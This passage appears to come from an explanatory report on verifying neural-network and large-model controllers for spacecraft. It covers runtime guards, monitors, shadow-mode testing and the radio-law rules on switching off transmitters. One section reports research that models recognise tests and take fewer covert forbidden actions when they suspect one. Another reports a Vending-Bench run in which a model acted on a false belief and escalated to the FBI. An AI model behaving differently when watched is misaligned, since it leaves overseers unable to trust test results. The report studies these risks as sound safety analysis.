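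InnoCube's conventional controller came within 1 degree on only five of 13 similar turns. But its designers needed an accuracy of only about 17 degrees and had not tuned it for precision, so the comparison doesn't show that a network is better than a well-tuned conventional controller.

The University of Würzburg suggests that such controllers could become vital for the survival of deep-space craft that nobody can help in time. The team did not train its network on the real satellite, which supports that suggestion. But it had used telemetry from orbit to correct the simulator's figures for the satellite's mass distribution, gyroscopes and unexpectedly strong magnetism. A craft out of contact from launch would have to fly with the uncorrected figures.

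### The Aerospace Corporation's staged tests

Hobbs and colleagues gave their network the higher-level task of choosing where a small satellite should point, while the satellite's existing control system drove the wheels. The network had to keep a sensor pointed within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

The team first ran thousands of simulations based on textbook equations of motion, including searches for conditions that would make the network fail. It then used a more detailed model of the satellite. After that, it did ten runs with the network on the flight processor and eight that also included a twin of the satellite's attitude-control electronics.

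These were closed-loop tests, in which each of the network's commands changed the simulated situation it responded to next. Engineers often test spacecraft software by replaying recorded data, which can show that the code runs correctly on the processor but not where a series of its decisions would lead.

The processor runs exposed two faults. The network was sending new directions too often for the satellite to settle between turns, so the team reduced the rate. There was also an error in how the software calculated the directions. A replay could easily have missed the first fault, because recorded data would not have shown the satellite failing to settle.

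In orbit, the satellite's attitude was usually within 5 degrees of its attitude in the ground runs, with the largest differences just after big turns. The team did the ground runs for this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting state. The match shows that the simulators represented the satellite well, but it was not a forecast. Hobbs and colleagues say an exact forecast is nearly impossible because nobody can know the starting state precisely days or weeks ahead.

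Even if all eight hardware runs passed, they would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure is below about 31%. Thousands of simulations can support a much lower figure, but only for the conditions the simulator includes. The hardware runs also did not include sensor or wheel failures, which are among the faults that matter most during a long period without contact.

The team also developed a monitor called BetterNet to predict when the network would perform badly. They fitted it to simulation results to estimate, from activity inside the network, whether the satellite would meet its two pointing requirements. When they ran it on the flight data, its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite stopped meeting the target requirement nearly six minutes later, at about 1,250 seconds, but stayed far enough from the Sun throughout.

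Six minutes is a useful warning, but the network had not failed. It correctly turned the sensor away as the Sun moved towards the target direction. If the Sun came within 15 degrees of the target, no controller could have met both requirements, because a sensor pointing within 30 degrees of the target would be at most 45 degrees from the Sun. A calculation of the Sun's position might have given the same warning. The flight therefore shows that the monitor can predict a kind of conflict that its simulations covered, but not that it would detect a new kind of fault, or how often it would raise a false alarm.

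### How a guard steps in

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which engineers distrust networks because they have had little testing, and this distrust limits further testing. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reports that methods for verifying a new kind of controller have tended to arrive years or decades after the controller. Guards offer a way to use networks despite these problems. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) explains that a guard lets designers separate the unverified network from a trusted program that checks its commands. Engineers then have to verify the trusted program, which is usually much simpler.

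Suppose a craft is approaching another at a speed *v* of 0.5 m/s, and its thrusters can slow it by *a* = 0.01 m/s². Ignoring the effects of orbital motion, its stopping distance is

*v*² ÷ 2*a* = 0.25 ÷ 0.02 = 12.5 m

A switching guard lets the network's commands through until the craft is 12.5 metres away, then hands control to a trusted controller that brakes fully. In practice, the guard has to switch earlier. If it checks once a second, the craft can travel half a metre between checks. If the thrusters took 20 seconds to respond, as InnoCube's wheels sometimes did, the craft would travel another 10 metres before it began to slow.

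A filtering guard changes the network's commands only as much as it needs to. At a distance *d*, the craft has a safety margin of

*h* = *d* − *v*² ÷ 2*a*

The craft can still stop in time as long as *h* is not negative. The guard enforces a barrier condition, which limits how fast the margin may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*

where *k* is a positive constant that engineers choose. A large margin may shrink quickly, but a margin of zero may not shrink at all. For this craft, the condition means that its acceleration towards the target can be at most *a*(*kh* ÷ *v* − 1). With *k* set to 0.02 per second and a speed of 0.5 m/s, the limits are:

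| Distance | Safety margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 27.5 m | 0.001 m/s², so the craft may speed up slightly |
| 30 m | 17.5 m | −0.003 m/s², which is gentle braking |
| 20 m | 7.5 m | −0.007 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | −0.01 m/s², which is full braking |

If the network commands no thrust at 30 metres, the filter changes this to braking at 0.003 m/s², the closest command that satisfies the condition. The filter in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) chooses commands the same way. Such a filter can enforce several constraints at once, but it needs access to low-level commands such as thrust. A guard for a network that only chooses directions, like the Aerospace Corporation's, has less control over torque and speed, so it may step in when it isn't strictly necessary.

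The Aerospace Corporation team left the results for its guard to a later paper. Würzburg's guard, the Safety Cage, never had to intervene. Its limits did not interfere with normal flight, but the December turns did not test whether it would stop a bad manoeuvre.

### When the guard has the wrong numbers

A guard calculates its limits from estimates of distance and speed. Suppose the craft in the example is approaching at 0.6 m/s, but its software estimates 0.5 m/s. It needs 18 metres to stop, so a switching guard that waits until 12.5 metres will let it hit the target at about 0.33 m/s. Proving the guard's formula correct would not prevent this. DART's collision-avoidance program failed in a similar way, because it used the same faulty navigation data as the program it was meant to protect against.

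Engineers can allow for errors of a known size. If the speed estimate may be wrong by 0.1 m/s and the distance estimate by 5 metres, the guard should act at an estimated 23 metres. This makes the craft more cautious than it usually needs to be, and a failed sensor can be wrong by far more than the allowance. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (2024) presents a barrier method for faulty or attacked sensors. In its simulated rendezvous, the chasing craft always stayed within the safe region, whereas a baseline method failed to keep a proper distance. Such methods can help, but a craft out of contact with the ground also needs sensors that do not all fail for the same reason.

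### What the guard falls back on

Once a guard has taken over from the network, something else has to control the craft. InnoCube's Safety Cage monitors rotation and wheel speed, among other things. If a reading passes its limit, the cage switches off the active controller and leaves the satellite idle until an operator resets it. This is safe for InnoCube, which has solar panels on every long side and collects enough power even while tumbling. A probe that has to keep an antenna pointed at Earth could lose contact if it were left idle. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a guard that puts a satellite into safe mode, where it turns its solar panels to the Sun and contacts ground control.

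Some fallbacks work without help from the ground. In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023), a backup controller steers a spacecraft onto a natural-motion path, which it can follow around the craft it is inspecting with little or no fuel. The spacecraft can wait on this path, though small disturbances will eventually change its course.

A backup that can finish the mission is better still for a long silence. Let *p* be the chance that the network makes a dangerous error, *m* the chance that the guard misses it, and *b* the chance that the backup then fails. The risk is

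*p*(*m* + (1 − *m*)*b*)

With invented values of 20%, 1% and 4%, this comes to about 1%, so even an unreliable network might be acceptable. But the calculation assumes that the guard and backup do not fail for the same reason as the network, and one bad sensor could feed wrong data to all three. The backup may also have to run the craft until contact resumes, in which case engineers need long-term evidence about the backup instead of the network. That evidence is easier to get if the backup is a simple controller with a long flight record. If no simple controller can do the job, the mission may fail even if the guard saves the craft.

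### The Glass Box proposal

Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, propose a guard that checks every command from an onboard AI system before it reaches the hardware. The guard applies six rules, covering spare power, temperature, collision risk, battery charge, radiation and the AI system's uncertainty. It approves a command that satisfies all six. Otherwise, it either blocks the command or flags it and substitutes a safe default, depending on how serious the problem is.

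In their worked example, a satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow when its AI system proposes to analyse wildfire images. The solar panels are producing 4.20 watts, the satellite is using 3.70, and the analysis would take another 0.52. That would leave the satellite 0.02 watts short, and the rule requires 0.5 watts to spare. The checker therefore postpones the analysis by six minutes, by which time the satellite is supposed to be back in sunlight.

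The example appears to contain a mistake. A satellite in the orbit described spends roughly half an hour of each orbit in shadow, so a six-minute delay would move the analysis into darkness. The power rule also compares the load with solar output alone and leaves out the battery, so no command could satisfy it in shadow, not even one to switch on a heater. Because these faults are in the requirements, even a perfect checker would enforce them.

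Barma and colleagues used automatic tools, including a model checker, to verify seven further rules about sequences of events against the first six. They label the work "Simulation only" and leave hardware measurements to later papers. The checker takes power, temperature and orbit from onboard models, so, like any other guard, it depends on correct estimates. One of the seven rules requires a flagged anomaly to reach the ground within two orbits, which is impossible for a craft that cannot transmit to Earth.

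### Learning after launch

Most trained networks are fixed before use and always give the same output for the same input. Hobbs and colleagues expect this to change in stages. At first, engineers will train and test networks only on the ground. Later, they may retrain them on the ground with flight data and send up new versions, as the Würzburg team did after its first test. Eventually, a spacecraft may train its own network in space.

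Each round of training produces a program different from the one tested before launch, and a small adjustment that improves one manoeuvre can make another worse. When engineers retrain on the ground, they can repeat the tests before sending the update. During a silence, the craft would have to approve its own updates. With one update a week, it would go through about 520 versions in ten years. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of introducing a fatal fault, the total risk would be about 5%, or five times a 1% allowance for the whole mission.

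A craft could also learn from bad data. If a gyroscope showed a rotation that was not happening, a network might learn to correct for it, and the learned error could remain after the craft switched to a good gyroscope.

Learning in flight could still be useful, because wheels wear out and sensors drift, and a fixed network can end up controlling a craft quite different from the one in its tests. Learning could help the network adapt, as STEREO-A's ground controllers adapted an ageing craft before it passed behind the Sun. Designers could limit the danger by keeping the launched version in protected memory, running a fixed set of simulated tests on board before accepting an update, and going back to the old version if performance fell. Engineers could verify that procedure before launch, although the onboard tests would cover only situations they had thought of.

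Hobbs and colleagues expect craft that learn in space to rely heavily on monitors and guards, and note that nobody has yet established concrete steps for verifying them. A monitor like BetterNet could become unreliable because engineers fit it to the internal activity of one network, and further training changes that activity. If a guard checks only distance, speed and thrust, the evidence gathered for it before launch remains valid however much the network changes, provided that the sensors and thrusters still perform as the guard's designers assumed.

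## What changes when a large model is put in charge?

The networks that flew on InnoCube and on the Aerospace Corporation's satellite only helped point the craft. AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans to give a neural network much more of mission control's work. In 2027 it intends to fly Autonomy-1, a satellite that will receive no commands after it separates from its rocket. A model called Solo will monitor the craft, detect faults and choose the response. Solo will be harder to check than a pointing network because it has far more possible choices and nobody can write a formula for a correct diagnosis.

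### How AstroForge lost Odin

AstroForge built its previous spacecraft, a 120 kg probe called Odin, to find out whether a particular asteroid was metallic. *Odin't* (Snowden, 2025) reports that AstroForge built it in under ten months for about $3.5 million and gave it a 30% chance of success. Odin's battery would last about two and a half hours unless the solar panels opened, and a test before shipment had shown a possible problem with opening them. The company knew this when it launched Odin on 26 February 2025.

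NASA's Deep Space Network had little room for a commercial mission, so AstroForge went through five companies to use ten antennas in six countries. *Ground Communications* (Gialich, 2025), written by AstroForge's chief executive, describes what happened at these stations.

| Station | What went wrong | Link affected |
|---|---|---|
| Azores | An amplifier for transmitting burned out less than a day before launch, and the site had no spare | Uplink |
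| Australia | Wrong settings prevented any communication for at least the first 45 minutes | Both |
| India, 18-metre dish | A new mobile-phone tower next to the dish caused heavy interference | Downlink |
| India, 32-metre dish | A test signal stuck on and drowned out everything else for a whole pass | Downlink |
| Kentucky | The receiving equipment lacked an amplifier, and US rules did not allow the site to transmit to Odin | Both |

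About seven hours after launch, a German amateur radio group picked up a 13-second signal. Gialich recounts in *Earning the Learnings* that the team needed hours to confirm that it came from Odin. The battery alone could not have lasted until that signal, so the panels must have supplied some power. Listeners detected a second signal later that day, but a recording fault corrupted the amateur group's copy.

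Meanwhile, Odin was moving away quickly. The beam of a large dish was only about 0.3 degrees wide, which at 300,000 km covers a circle about 1,570 km across. As the team became less certain of Odin's position, they were less likely to be pointing the dish at it. The smaller dishes had wider beams but were soon too weak to reach the craft.

AstroForge's leading theory was that the panels had not fully opened and locked. Another was that Odin was tumbling slowly, so that its antenna pointed towards Earth only occasionally. The company could not tell which was right, or whether the craft would have recovered if the stations had worked. Gialich writes that the station failures "possibly even ended our mission". Odin had controllers, but they had little chance of rescuing it, because the wait for a working antenna was longer than the time they had. In the earlier notation, Odin's *g* was close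 to zero for most faults.

### The case for fewer commands

Only a few commercial dishes are large enough for deep space, and many belong to national agencies that lease them out. Each dish needs its own agreement and its own tests. For Odin, engineers planned and ran every contact by hand. Snowden says everyone at the company was on call all the time and some staff slept in trailers in the loading dock. A small team can work this way for a few days, but it probably couldn't run a fleet this way. If ten craft each needed eight hours of contact a day, they would occupy more than three large dishes around the clock.

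This is a good argument for contacting spacecraft less often, but a weaker one for never commanding them. AstroForge claims that its spacecraft platform can run for more than a week without ground contact and can take software updates by radio, according to SatNow's *AstroForge Advances DeepSpace Bus for Commercial Deep Space Payload Missions*. Replacing a daily contact with a weekly one of the same length saves six-sevenths of the antenna time. Ending the weekly contact as well would save only the remaining seventh and would remove any chance of rescuing the spacecraft from the ground.

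Even a craft that needs no commands has to send its data to the ground. Four of the five stations in the table had faults that affected reception, so an autonomous Odin would have fully avoided only the problem in the Azores. It could still have kept working in the meantime and sent its data again later if its panels and pointing were sound.

AstroForge has also adopted more ordinary remedies. It plans to test its ground stations more thoroughly and to have two in view when its next deep-space craft separates from the rocket. The new craft also has a much better radio link. All but one of the stations used for Odin should be able to command the new craft from 15 million km away, whereas only the most powerful could reach Odin at 2 million km. Engineers know how to verify these kinds of changes, which reduce much of the risk that Odin's controllers faced.

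On the other hand, an autonomous craft has an easy standard to beat when the mission it replaces has a 30% chance of success. Three successful flights in a row would show with 95% confidence that the autonomous craft fails no more than 70% of the time, since a craft with a 30% chance of success would manage that only 2.7% of the time. Showing that it meets the 1% failure target used earlier would take 299 successful flights in a row. A company that can accept losing most of its probes could therefore gather enough evidence by flying them, which NASA could not do with a mission like Cassini.

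### What AstroForge wants Solo to do

Solo is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. It learns which earlier parts of a long sequence help predict what comes next. In a language model the sequence is text, but it can also be a history of temperatures, voltages and wheel speeds.

According to AstroForge's description, quoted in N+'s *Compañía de Minería Espacial Lanzará su Primera Misión Autónoma en 2027*, Solo monitors the craft's state over time, detects unusual behaviour, determines a suitable response and coordinates the onboard systems that carry it out. That covers observing, diagnosing and commanding, three of the four jobs of ground oversight. The fourth is changing the software, which finally fixed the faults on Pathfinder and Spirit.

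Solo runs above AstroForge's existing flight software, which is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same commands. That software could act as a runtime guard if it can reject Solo's commands. But a guard works best when a simple formula can define the danger, such as one for stopping distance. Suppose a reaction wheel slows down while its temperature rises. A bearing may be failing, a sensor may be wrong, or the supply voltage may have dropped. Switching to the spare wheel, ignoring the sensor and turning off other equipment are all safe in themselves. A guard can confirm that, but it cannot determine which of them deals with the fault, and the wrong one might replace a good wheel with a bad one.

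A large model also has too many inputs for the proofs described earlier. InnoCube's network took in 39 numbers. A model like Solo would take in 288,000 if it were given 200 measurements a minute for the past day. Current tools already struggle with a docking problem described by four numbers.

Safe mode is a harder problem because no one on the ground will be able to decide when Autonomy-1 should leave it. A single false alarm could stop the mission for good if Solo cannot end safe mode, but letting Solo end it would make the craft's last protection against Solo's mistakes depend on Solo's own judgement. One solution would be a timer that ends safe mode after a fixed period and starts a simple backup programme without Solo, much like the one Voyager 2's controllers loaded. Engineers could check that programme thoroughly before launch, and the craft would still do some useful work if Solo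 failed.

### Shadow mode on DeepSpace-2

*Without a single command from the ground* (Wall, 2026) reports that before Autonomy-1, AstroForge plans to run Solo in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, a craft meant to meet a near-Earth asteroid. DeepSpace-2 appears to be the craft the company previously called Vestri, since it has the same mass and planned launch. In June 2026, Payload's *AstroForge Completes its DeepSpace-2 Spacecraft* reported that the main flight hardware was assembled and that launch was due by the end of the year. By late September, AstroForge had changed the date at the top of its website to 2027.

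In shadow mode, Solo will receive live readings and choose actions, but the craft will not carry them out. This can show engineers what a simulator cannot: whether Solo runs reliably on a real flight computer with real sensor noise and missing data, how many false alarms it raises, and how its diagnoses of real faults compare with their own, including which came first.

The weakness of shadow mode is that Solo's decisions never change what happens next. The craft's next condition depends on its current condition and the action taken, and that action always comes from the controllers or the ordinary flight software. If Solo wrongly decides to switch off a heater, the heater stays on, the next temperature reading is normal, and Solo's next decision may be good. The log shows one mistake. If Solo were in command, the fuel line would begin to cool, and Solo would have to deal with readings that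 appear nowhere in the log.

As a pessimistic example, suppose that Solo makes a wrong choice once in 1,000 decisions, but that its first mistake puts the craft in a condition so unfamiliar that every later choice is wrong too. Over 100 decisions in shadow mode, engineers would count an average of 0.1 mistakes. With Solo in command, the average would be about 4.9, nearly 50 times as many. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell showed that when a program learns by copying an expert, its total mistakes can grow with the square of the number of decisions. A real craft would usually do better than the one in this example, because its fault protection would correct some of the mistakes.

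Shadow mode can also make Solo look worse than it is. If Solo and the controllers choose different responses to a fault, both might have worked, but only the controllers' choice is tried.

Serious faults are also rare. Suppose DeepSpace-2 has five during its mission and Solo diagnoses them all correctly. By the testing bound, Solo's error rate on such faults could still be as high as 45%. Months of quiet flight would provide thousands more decisions, but almost all would be decisions to do nothing.

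Engineers could learn more from each disagreement in the trial by loading the craft's exact condition at that moment into a simulator, letting Solo take over and seeing where its decisions led. That would turn a shadow test into a closed-loop test, although the result would be only as reliable as the simulator. They could also let Solo control something harmless on DeepSpace-2, such as when to take practice pictures, and then the whole craft for an hour, a day and a week, while controllers could still take back control. Rosetta's team rehearsed hibernation in the same way.

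The schedule may not leave time for this. N+ gives early 2027 as the launch date for both DeepSpace-2 and Autonomy-1. If they launch within a few weeks of each other, the second will fly before the company has learned much about Solo from the first.

### Autonomy-1

AstroForge plans to fly Autonomy-1 in Earth orbit with COMPASS, an instrument from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that measures the solar wind. Signal delay in Earth orbit is short, so the lack of contact with the ground will be deliberate, as it was for DART in 2005.

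According to Wall, the company presents Autonomy-1 as the first mission to do everything after separation without a command from the ground. Whether it would be the first depends on what counts as a mission, since Sputnik 1, launched in 1957, could transmit but not receive commands. Sputnik had almost nothing to decide, though, and a craft that diagnoses its own faults for a whole mission would be new.

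It isn't yet clear whether Autonomy-1 will have a command receiver. N+ reports that the craft will be unable to receive instructions, but quotes the company as saying that it will keep up one-way communication with Earth and transmit telemetry and scientific data. That could describe a craft with no receiver, or one with a receiver that controllers have promised not to use. Both designs would test Solo equally well, but, as with DART, only a craft with a receiver could be stopped if it behaved dangerously. Radio law may also limit AstroForge's choice.

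Autonomy-1 will give better evidence about Solo's decisions than shadow mode can, because each decision will affect the next. The telemetry should let engineers follow the decisions as they happen. But one successful flight would be weak evidence of how often such flights fail, because the testing bound would still allow a failure rate as high as 95%.

If the mission succeeds, Solo might also not be the main reason. STEREO-A survived 105 days behind the Sun on fixed rules, and a small satellite with one instrument might get through an uneventful mission on ordinary flight software alone. AstroForge could test this by replaying each fault in a simulator with Solo switched off. If the simulated craft usually recovered anyway, the flight would have shown only that Solo does no harm, which is still worth knowing. The most informative result would be Solo handling a fault that the fixed rules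 could not, but AstroForge cannot schedule such a fault without creating it deliberately.

### A model that planned drives on Mars

Engineers have already used a general-purpose model more cautiously in a space mission. In December 2025, staff at JPL had Claude, a model made by Anthropic, plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. Claude used images and slope data from orbit to choose a series of points for the rover to drive through. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a software replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL.

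The rover drivers also reviewed the routes themselves and, by Anthropic's account, made only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides, so the drivers divided the route there more finely. A spacecraft on its own often can't correct for missing information either, because a model can only use the sensors that its designers connected to it.

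JPL's engineers had time to check a finished plan and only had to show that two particular routes were safe on ground they had already mapped. Before launching Autonomy-1, AstroForge has to show that Solo will choose well in situations nobody has seen yet. The drives are therefore good evidence that a large model can produce usable plans for a spacecraft, but little evidence of what happens when no one checks the plans.

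### Models that recognise a test

Most evidence about how large models behave when left in charge comes from Claude and other general models. Solo is likely to be far smaller, because AstroForge's *DEEPSPACE-2* lists 2 kW of power for that craft, while a single server with eight of the chips that usually run the largest models can draw about 10 kW. Findings about the large models may not apply to a small one trained for spacecraft.

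Large models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2025, Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave several models a mixture of test material and records of real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*). The best model separated the two much better than chance, though not as well as people did. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published the same year by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that suspecting a test can change how a model behaves. The models took fewer forbidden covert actions when their reasoning showed this suspicion. When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

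A model trained only on spacecraft readings has probably had no exposure to the idea of a test, and has no basis for behaving better during one. The concern that a model will behave better in tests than in flight would apply more directly to Solo if AstroForge built it from a general language model. A long silence might be a cue that the model is not being tested, because the craft's log would show that no command had arrived for weeks.

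The problem also has a simpler form, which doesn't require the network to understand anything. Simulated readings differ from real ones in small ways; for example, the noise may be too regular, or a sensor may never skip a value. A network can learn to depend on such details during training, then do well in every simulation and badly in flight. Engineers can check for this by training a second network to tell simulated readings from real ones. If it succeeds easily, Solo could be picking up the same differences, and the team should improve the simulator before trusting its results. DeepSpace-2 would supply the real readings for this check, which may be one of the best uses of its flight.

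### Hours of evidence for months of silence

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. In May 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure horizons beyond about 16 hours, and Rosetta's hibernation lasted more than 1,400 times as long as that.

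That comparison is less damning than it looks, because a time horizon measures how hard a task is and doesn't directly measure how long a model can keep running. Watching a healthy craft for two years is a long series of easy tasks. The horizon matters more when something unusual breaks, as it did on Pathfinder and Voyager 1. People saved both missions, but a team took nearly 18 hours to reproduce and diagnose Pathfinder's resets, and Voyager 1's engineers worked for months.

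A 50% success rate is also far too low for a craft that gets one attempt. If a model with a 16-hour horizon has a constant chance of failing per hour of task length, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 14 minutes or less. METR's tasks are mostly about software, where a model can usually try again after an error, so the figures might be better or worse for spacecraft faults. A small model trained on thousands of simulated failures could handle familiar faults better than a general model but still fail on new kinds.

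Large models can also fail when they run for a long time. In *Vending-Bench*, from early 2025, Backlund and Petersson had language models manage a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices over many simulated months. Even the best models failed badly in some runs. In one, the model treated a delivery as complete before it had arrived, could not restock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging its daily fee of $2, the model tried to report a crime to the FBI. The failures were not clearly linked to when the model's memory filled up. Later models have done much better, making steady profits over a simulated year, so these results are no longer a good guide to how often such failures happen.

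The way that run failed is still relevant to Solo. The model made one wrong assumption, recorded it, and then treated its own record as evidence. A spacecraft model that reads its past diagnoses could do the same. If it once decided that a working gyroscope had failed, that entry might influence every decision for the rest of the silence.

Designers could have the craft erase Solo's record at regular intervals, so that Solo has to diagnose the craft again from the sensors. Like a reboot, this would clear a mistaken belief, but the mistake would return if a faulty sensor had caused it. It would also erase anything useful that Solo had worked out, such as which of two thermometers to distrust. A safer design would keep the raw readings and delete only the conclusions, so that Solo could reach the correct ones again. Engineers could test this before launch by planting false diagnoses in the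 record and measuring how long Solo takes to reject them.

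## May an operator launch a spacecraft it cannot command?

Even if AstroForge could show that Solo works, it would still need a licence to transmit from Autonomy-1. The main space treaties do not clearly forbid an operator from launching a craft it cannot command, but international radio rules require every craft that transmits to carry a device that lets people on the ground turn off its transmitter. A transmitting craft without a receiver breaks that rule, even if it has the kind of onboard timer that US rules accept. A simple receiver that controls only the transmitter would probably comply, but it would not let anyone prevent a collision.

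### What a state has to supervise

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their own and their companies' activities in space, and liable for damage their space objects cause, according to a summary by UNOOSA, the UN's space office. Under Article VI, private missions "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" (text published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator). This duty did not apply to DART, which NASA flew itself, but it would apply to a mission by a company like AstroForge.

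The treaty does not define supervision, and the term may mean only that the state has to watch the operator. A regulator can license a company, demand reports, inspect its records and fine it whether or not the company's spacecraft has a receiver. The wording of Article VI supports this reading, because it places the activities of "non-governmental entities" under supervision, and those entities are companies and other organisations, not machines.

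Supervision may instead require someone to have technical control over the craft. A regulator that sees from telemetry that a craft is heading for a collision, but can only fine its owner, is hardly supervising the flight. The word "continuing" also shows that the duty does not end when the state issues a licence.

But if the treaty required states to be able to command their craft at every moment, they would breach it whenever a receiver failed or a probe passed behind the Sun. A weaker rule would require only that a craft be able to receive commands at launch. The treaty contains no such rule, although its drafters knew of at least one craft without a receiver, Sputnik 1. The absence of a rule is only weak evidence of what they intended, because Sputnik was so simple and its batteries lasted only about three weeks.

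Under Article VIII, the state that has a space object on its registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space. "Control" here more naturally means legal authority than the ability to send commands, since otherwise states would lose control over every dead satellite. That authority includes the power to make rules for the craft and decide who may approach or remove it, and the state keeps it even if the craft's radio fails.

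The duty is therefore better read as a duty to watch the operator, but this reading makes the launch decision more important. A regulator can normally order an operator to change a craft's behaviour after launch. If nobody can command the craft, the regulator has to judge the evidence for its safety before launch, taking into account all the testing difficulties described earlier.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radios on private US satellites, is moving towards lighter review. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) describes its new system as "default to yes". Applicants certify that they meet the rules, and staff concentrate on applications that lack a required certification or raise certain other issues, such as foreign ownership. This may work well for ordinary satellites, whose operators can correct mistakes in flight. It is less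 suitable for a craft that its operator cannot correct after launch, unless the lack of a command link triggers closer review.

### Who is at fault when the software decided?

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay if its space object injures people or damages property on the ground, or hits an aircraft in flight, whether or not anyone was careless. It is liable for damage to another state's craft in space only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. The Convention does not define fault.

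DART's collision with MUBLCOM shows what a claimant might have to prove. The Convention did not apply because both craft were American. If MUBLCOM had belonged to another country, that country would have had to look for fault in the work done before launch, because DART's controllers could not intervene during the flight. It could have pointed to several failings, including the missing command link and a late software change that was poorly tested. It would not have had to identify which engineer was at fault, because the United States would have been responsible for all of them. But it would have needed evidence, and NASA withheld the full investigation report.

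A learned model could make fault much harder to prove, because it can choose wrongly even if its engineers followed every accepted practice. Suppose regulators accept a 1% chance of failure for each craft, and 100 careful operators each launch one. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A failure would therefore not show that its operator had been less careful than other operators. If the engineers had approved the software ten years before the failure, some might also have left the company, and the software's training records might be incomplete.

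Tricco, Almenar and colleagues, in *The protection of AI-based space systems from a data-driven governance perspective*, ask what fault would mean in such cases. They consider whether the state of the developer who trained the software is at fault, or whether the AI system should have its own legal personality, without settling the question. But the Convention makes launching states liable, and the developer's state may have had no part in the launch. An AI system with legal personality would also need someone else to provide the money to pay a claim.

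A claimant could argue instead that launching without a command link was itself the fault. That argument would be reasonable against DART, which could have carried an emergency link, but weaker as a general rule. Operators lawfully launch many small satellites without thrusters, which cannot avoid a collision even when they receive commands. A craft with thrusters but no receiver is more dangerous, because it can move in ways that other operators do not expect.

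States could avoid the argument about fault by agreeing to pay for any damage done by a craft they cannot command, as they already do for damage on the ground. That would compensate victims and give states a reason to examine such craft carefully before launch, but it would not by itself make the craft safer.

### The rule on switching off a transmitter

The Radio Regulations, a treaty administered by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), contain a more concrete rule. No. 22.1, as given in ITU's *Space services*, requires space stations to carry devices to ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" whenever the Regulations require them to stop transmitting. A "space station" here means any radio station on a spacecraft, and telecommand means remote control by signal.

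In January 2003 the ITU's radio bureau reminded all member states of the rule, because designers of some satellites in congested frequency bands might have been leaving these devices out. *Cessation of emissions* (ITU, 2003) explains that without them, operators cannot reduce possible interference by temporarily switching off a transmitter. The International Amateur Radio Union's guidance on controlling satellites (IARU, 2019) adds that operators would want anyone who interfered with them to stop quickly, so they should be able to do the same for others.

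In April 2010, Intelsat's communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands but kept transmitting as it drifted towards other satellites. Controllers regained control only in December, after its battery had run down and its electronics had reset. Galaxy 15 had a receiver, so meeting No. 22.1 at launch does not guarantee that the off-switch will work later.

No. 22.1 concerns the equipment a craft carries, and does not require that commands can reach it at all times. STEREO-A could be out of reach behind the Sun for 105 days without breaking the rule. Rosetta transmitted nothing during its hibernation, so it had no transmissions to stop. The rule therefore allows long periods without contact, but not a transmitting craft designed without any way to receive a command.

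US rules for most private craft are looser. The FCC requires that a station be able to stop transmitting, and it accepts "battery life, timing devices, ground command, etc." as the means if they ensure "definite cessation". It adopted this text on 22 July 2026 as part of a new set of satellite rules. FindLaw's *Cessation of emissions* reproduces the old rule, which lists the same devices, so either version gives the same result.

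Amateur satellites, which are built by radio hobbyists, face a stricter US rule. The eCFR's *Space station* requires operators to be able to stop the satellites' transmissions by telecommand whenever the FCC orders it. These satellites therefore need a receiver, while the general rule would let a company's satellite rely on a timer.

### A timer, an exemption or a receiver

On a plain reading, different designs would meet these rules as follows.

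| Design | ITU No. 22.1 | General US rule | US amateur rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No receiver and no automatic cut-off | No | No | No |
| No receiver, but a timer that ends transmission | No | Yes | No |
| A receiver that can only switch the transmitter off and on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A full command receiver that can also stop the transmitter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A timer ensures that transmission ends eventually, but not when another operator needs it to. If it runs out two years after launch and the craft begins to interfere with another satellite in the third month, the interference could last 21 months. Transmitting for only ten minutes a day would reduce the craft's airtime to 0.7%, but those ten minutes could still coincide with another operator's contact with its satellite. The craft could not easily detect the interference itself, because it would occur at a receiver on Earth or on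 another satellite.

The timer could also leave the operator in breach of another US rule. If a craft causes harmful interference, the FCC requires its operator to take "all measures necessary" to resolve it. An operator without a command link might meet the equipment rule at launch but have no way to meet this one if someone later reported interference.

The FCC can waive its own rules if it finds that a waiver is in the public interest, but that would not change the United States' duties to other countries. No. 4.4 of the Radio Regulations provides a form of exemption. It allows a state to assign a frequency that departs from the other provisions, on condition that the station causes no harmful interference to stations that follow the rules. The general principle in No. 0.4, in Overheid.nl's *Radioreglement 1979, Dubai, 15-12-2023* (2023), is that every station must operate without causing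 such interference. An exemption would therefore depend on showing before launch that a craft nobody can switch off will never cause harmful interference. Low power and a little-used frequency would help, but a fault can also move a transmitter off its frequency.

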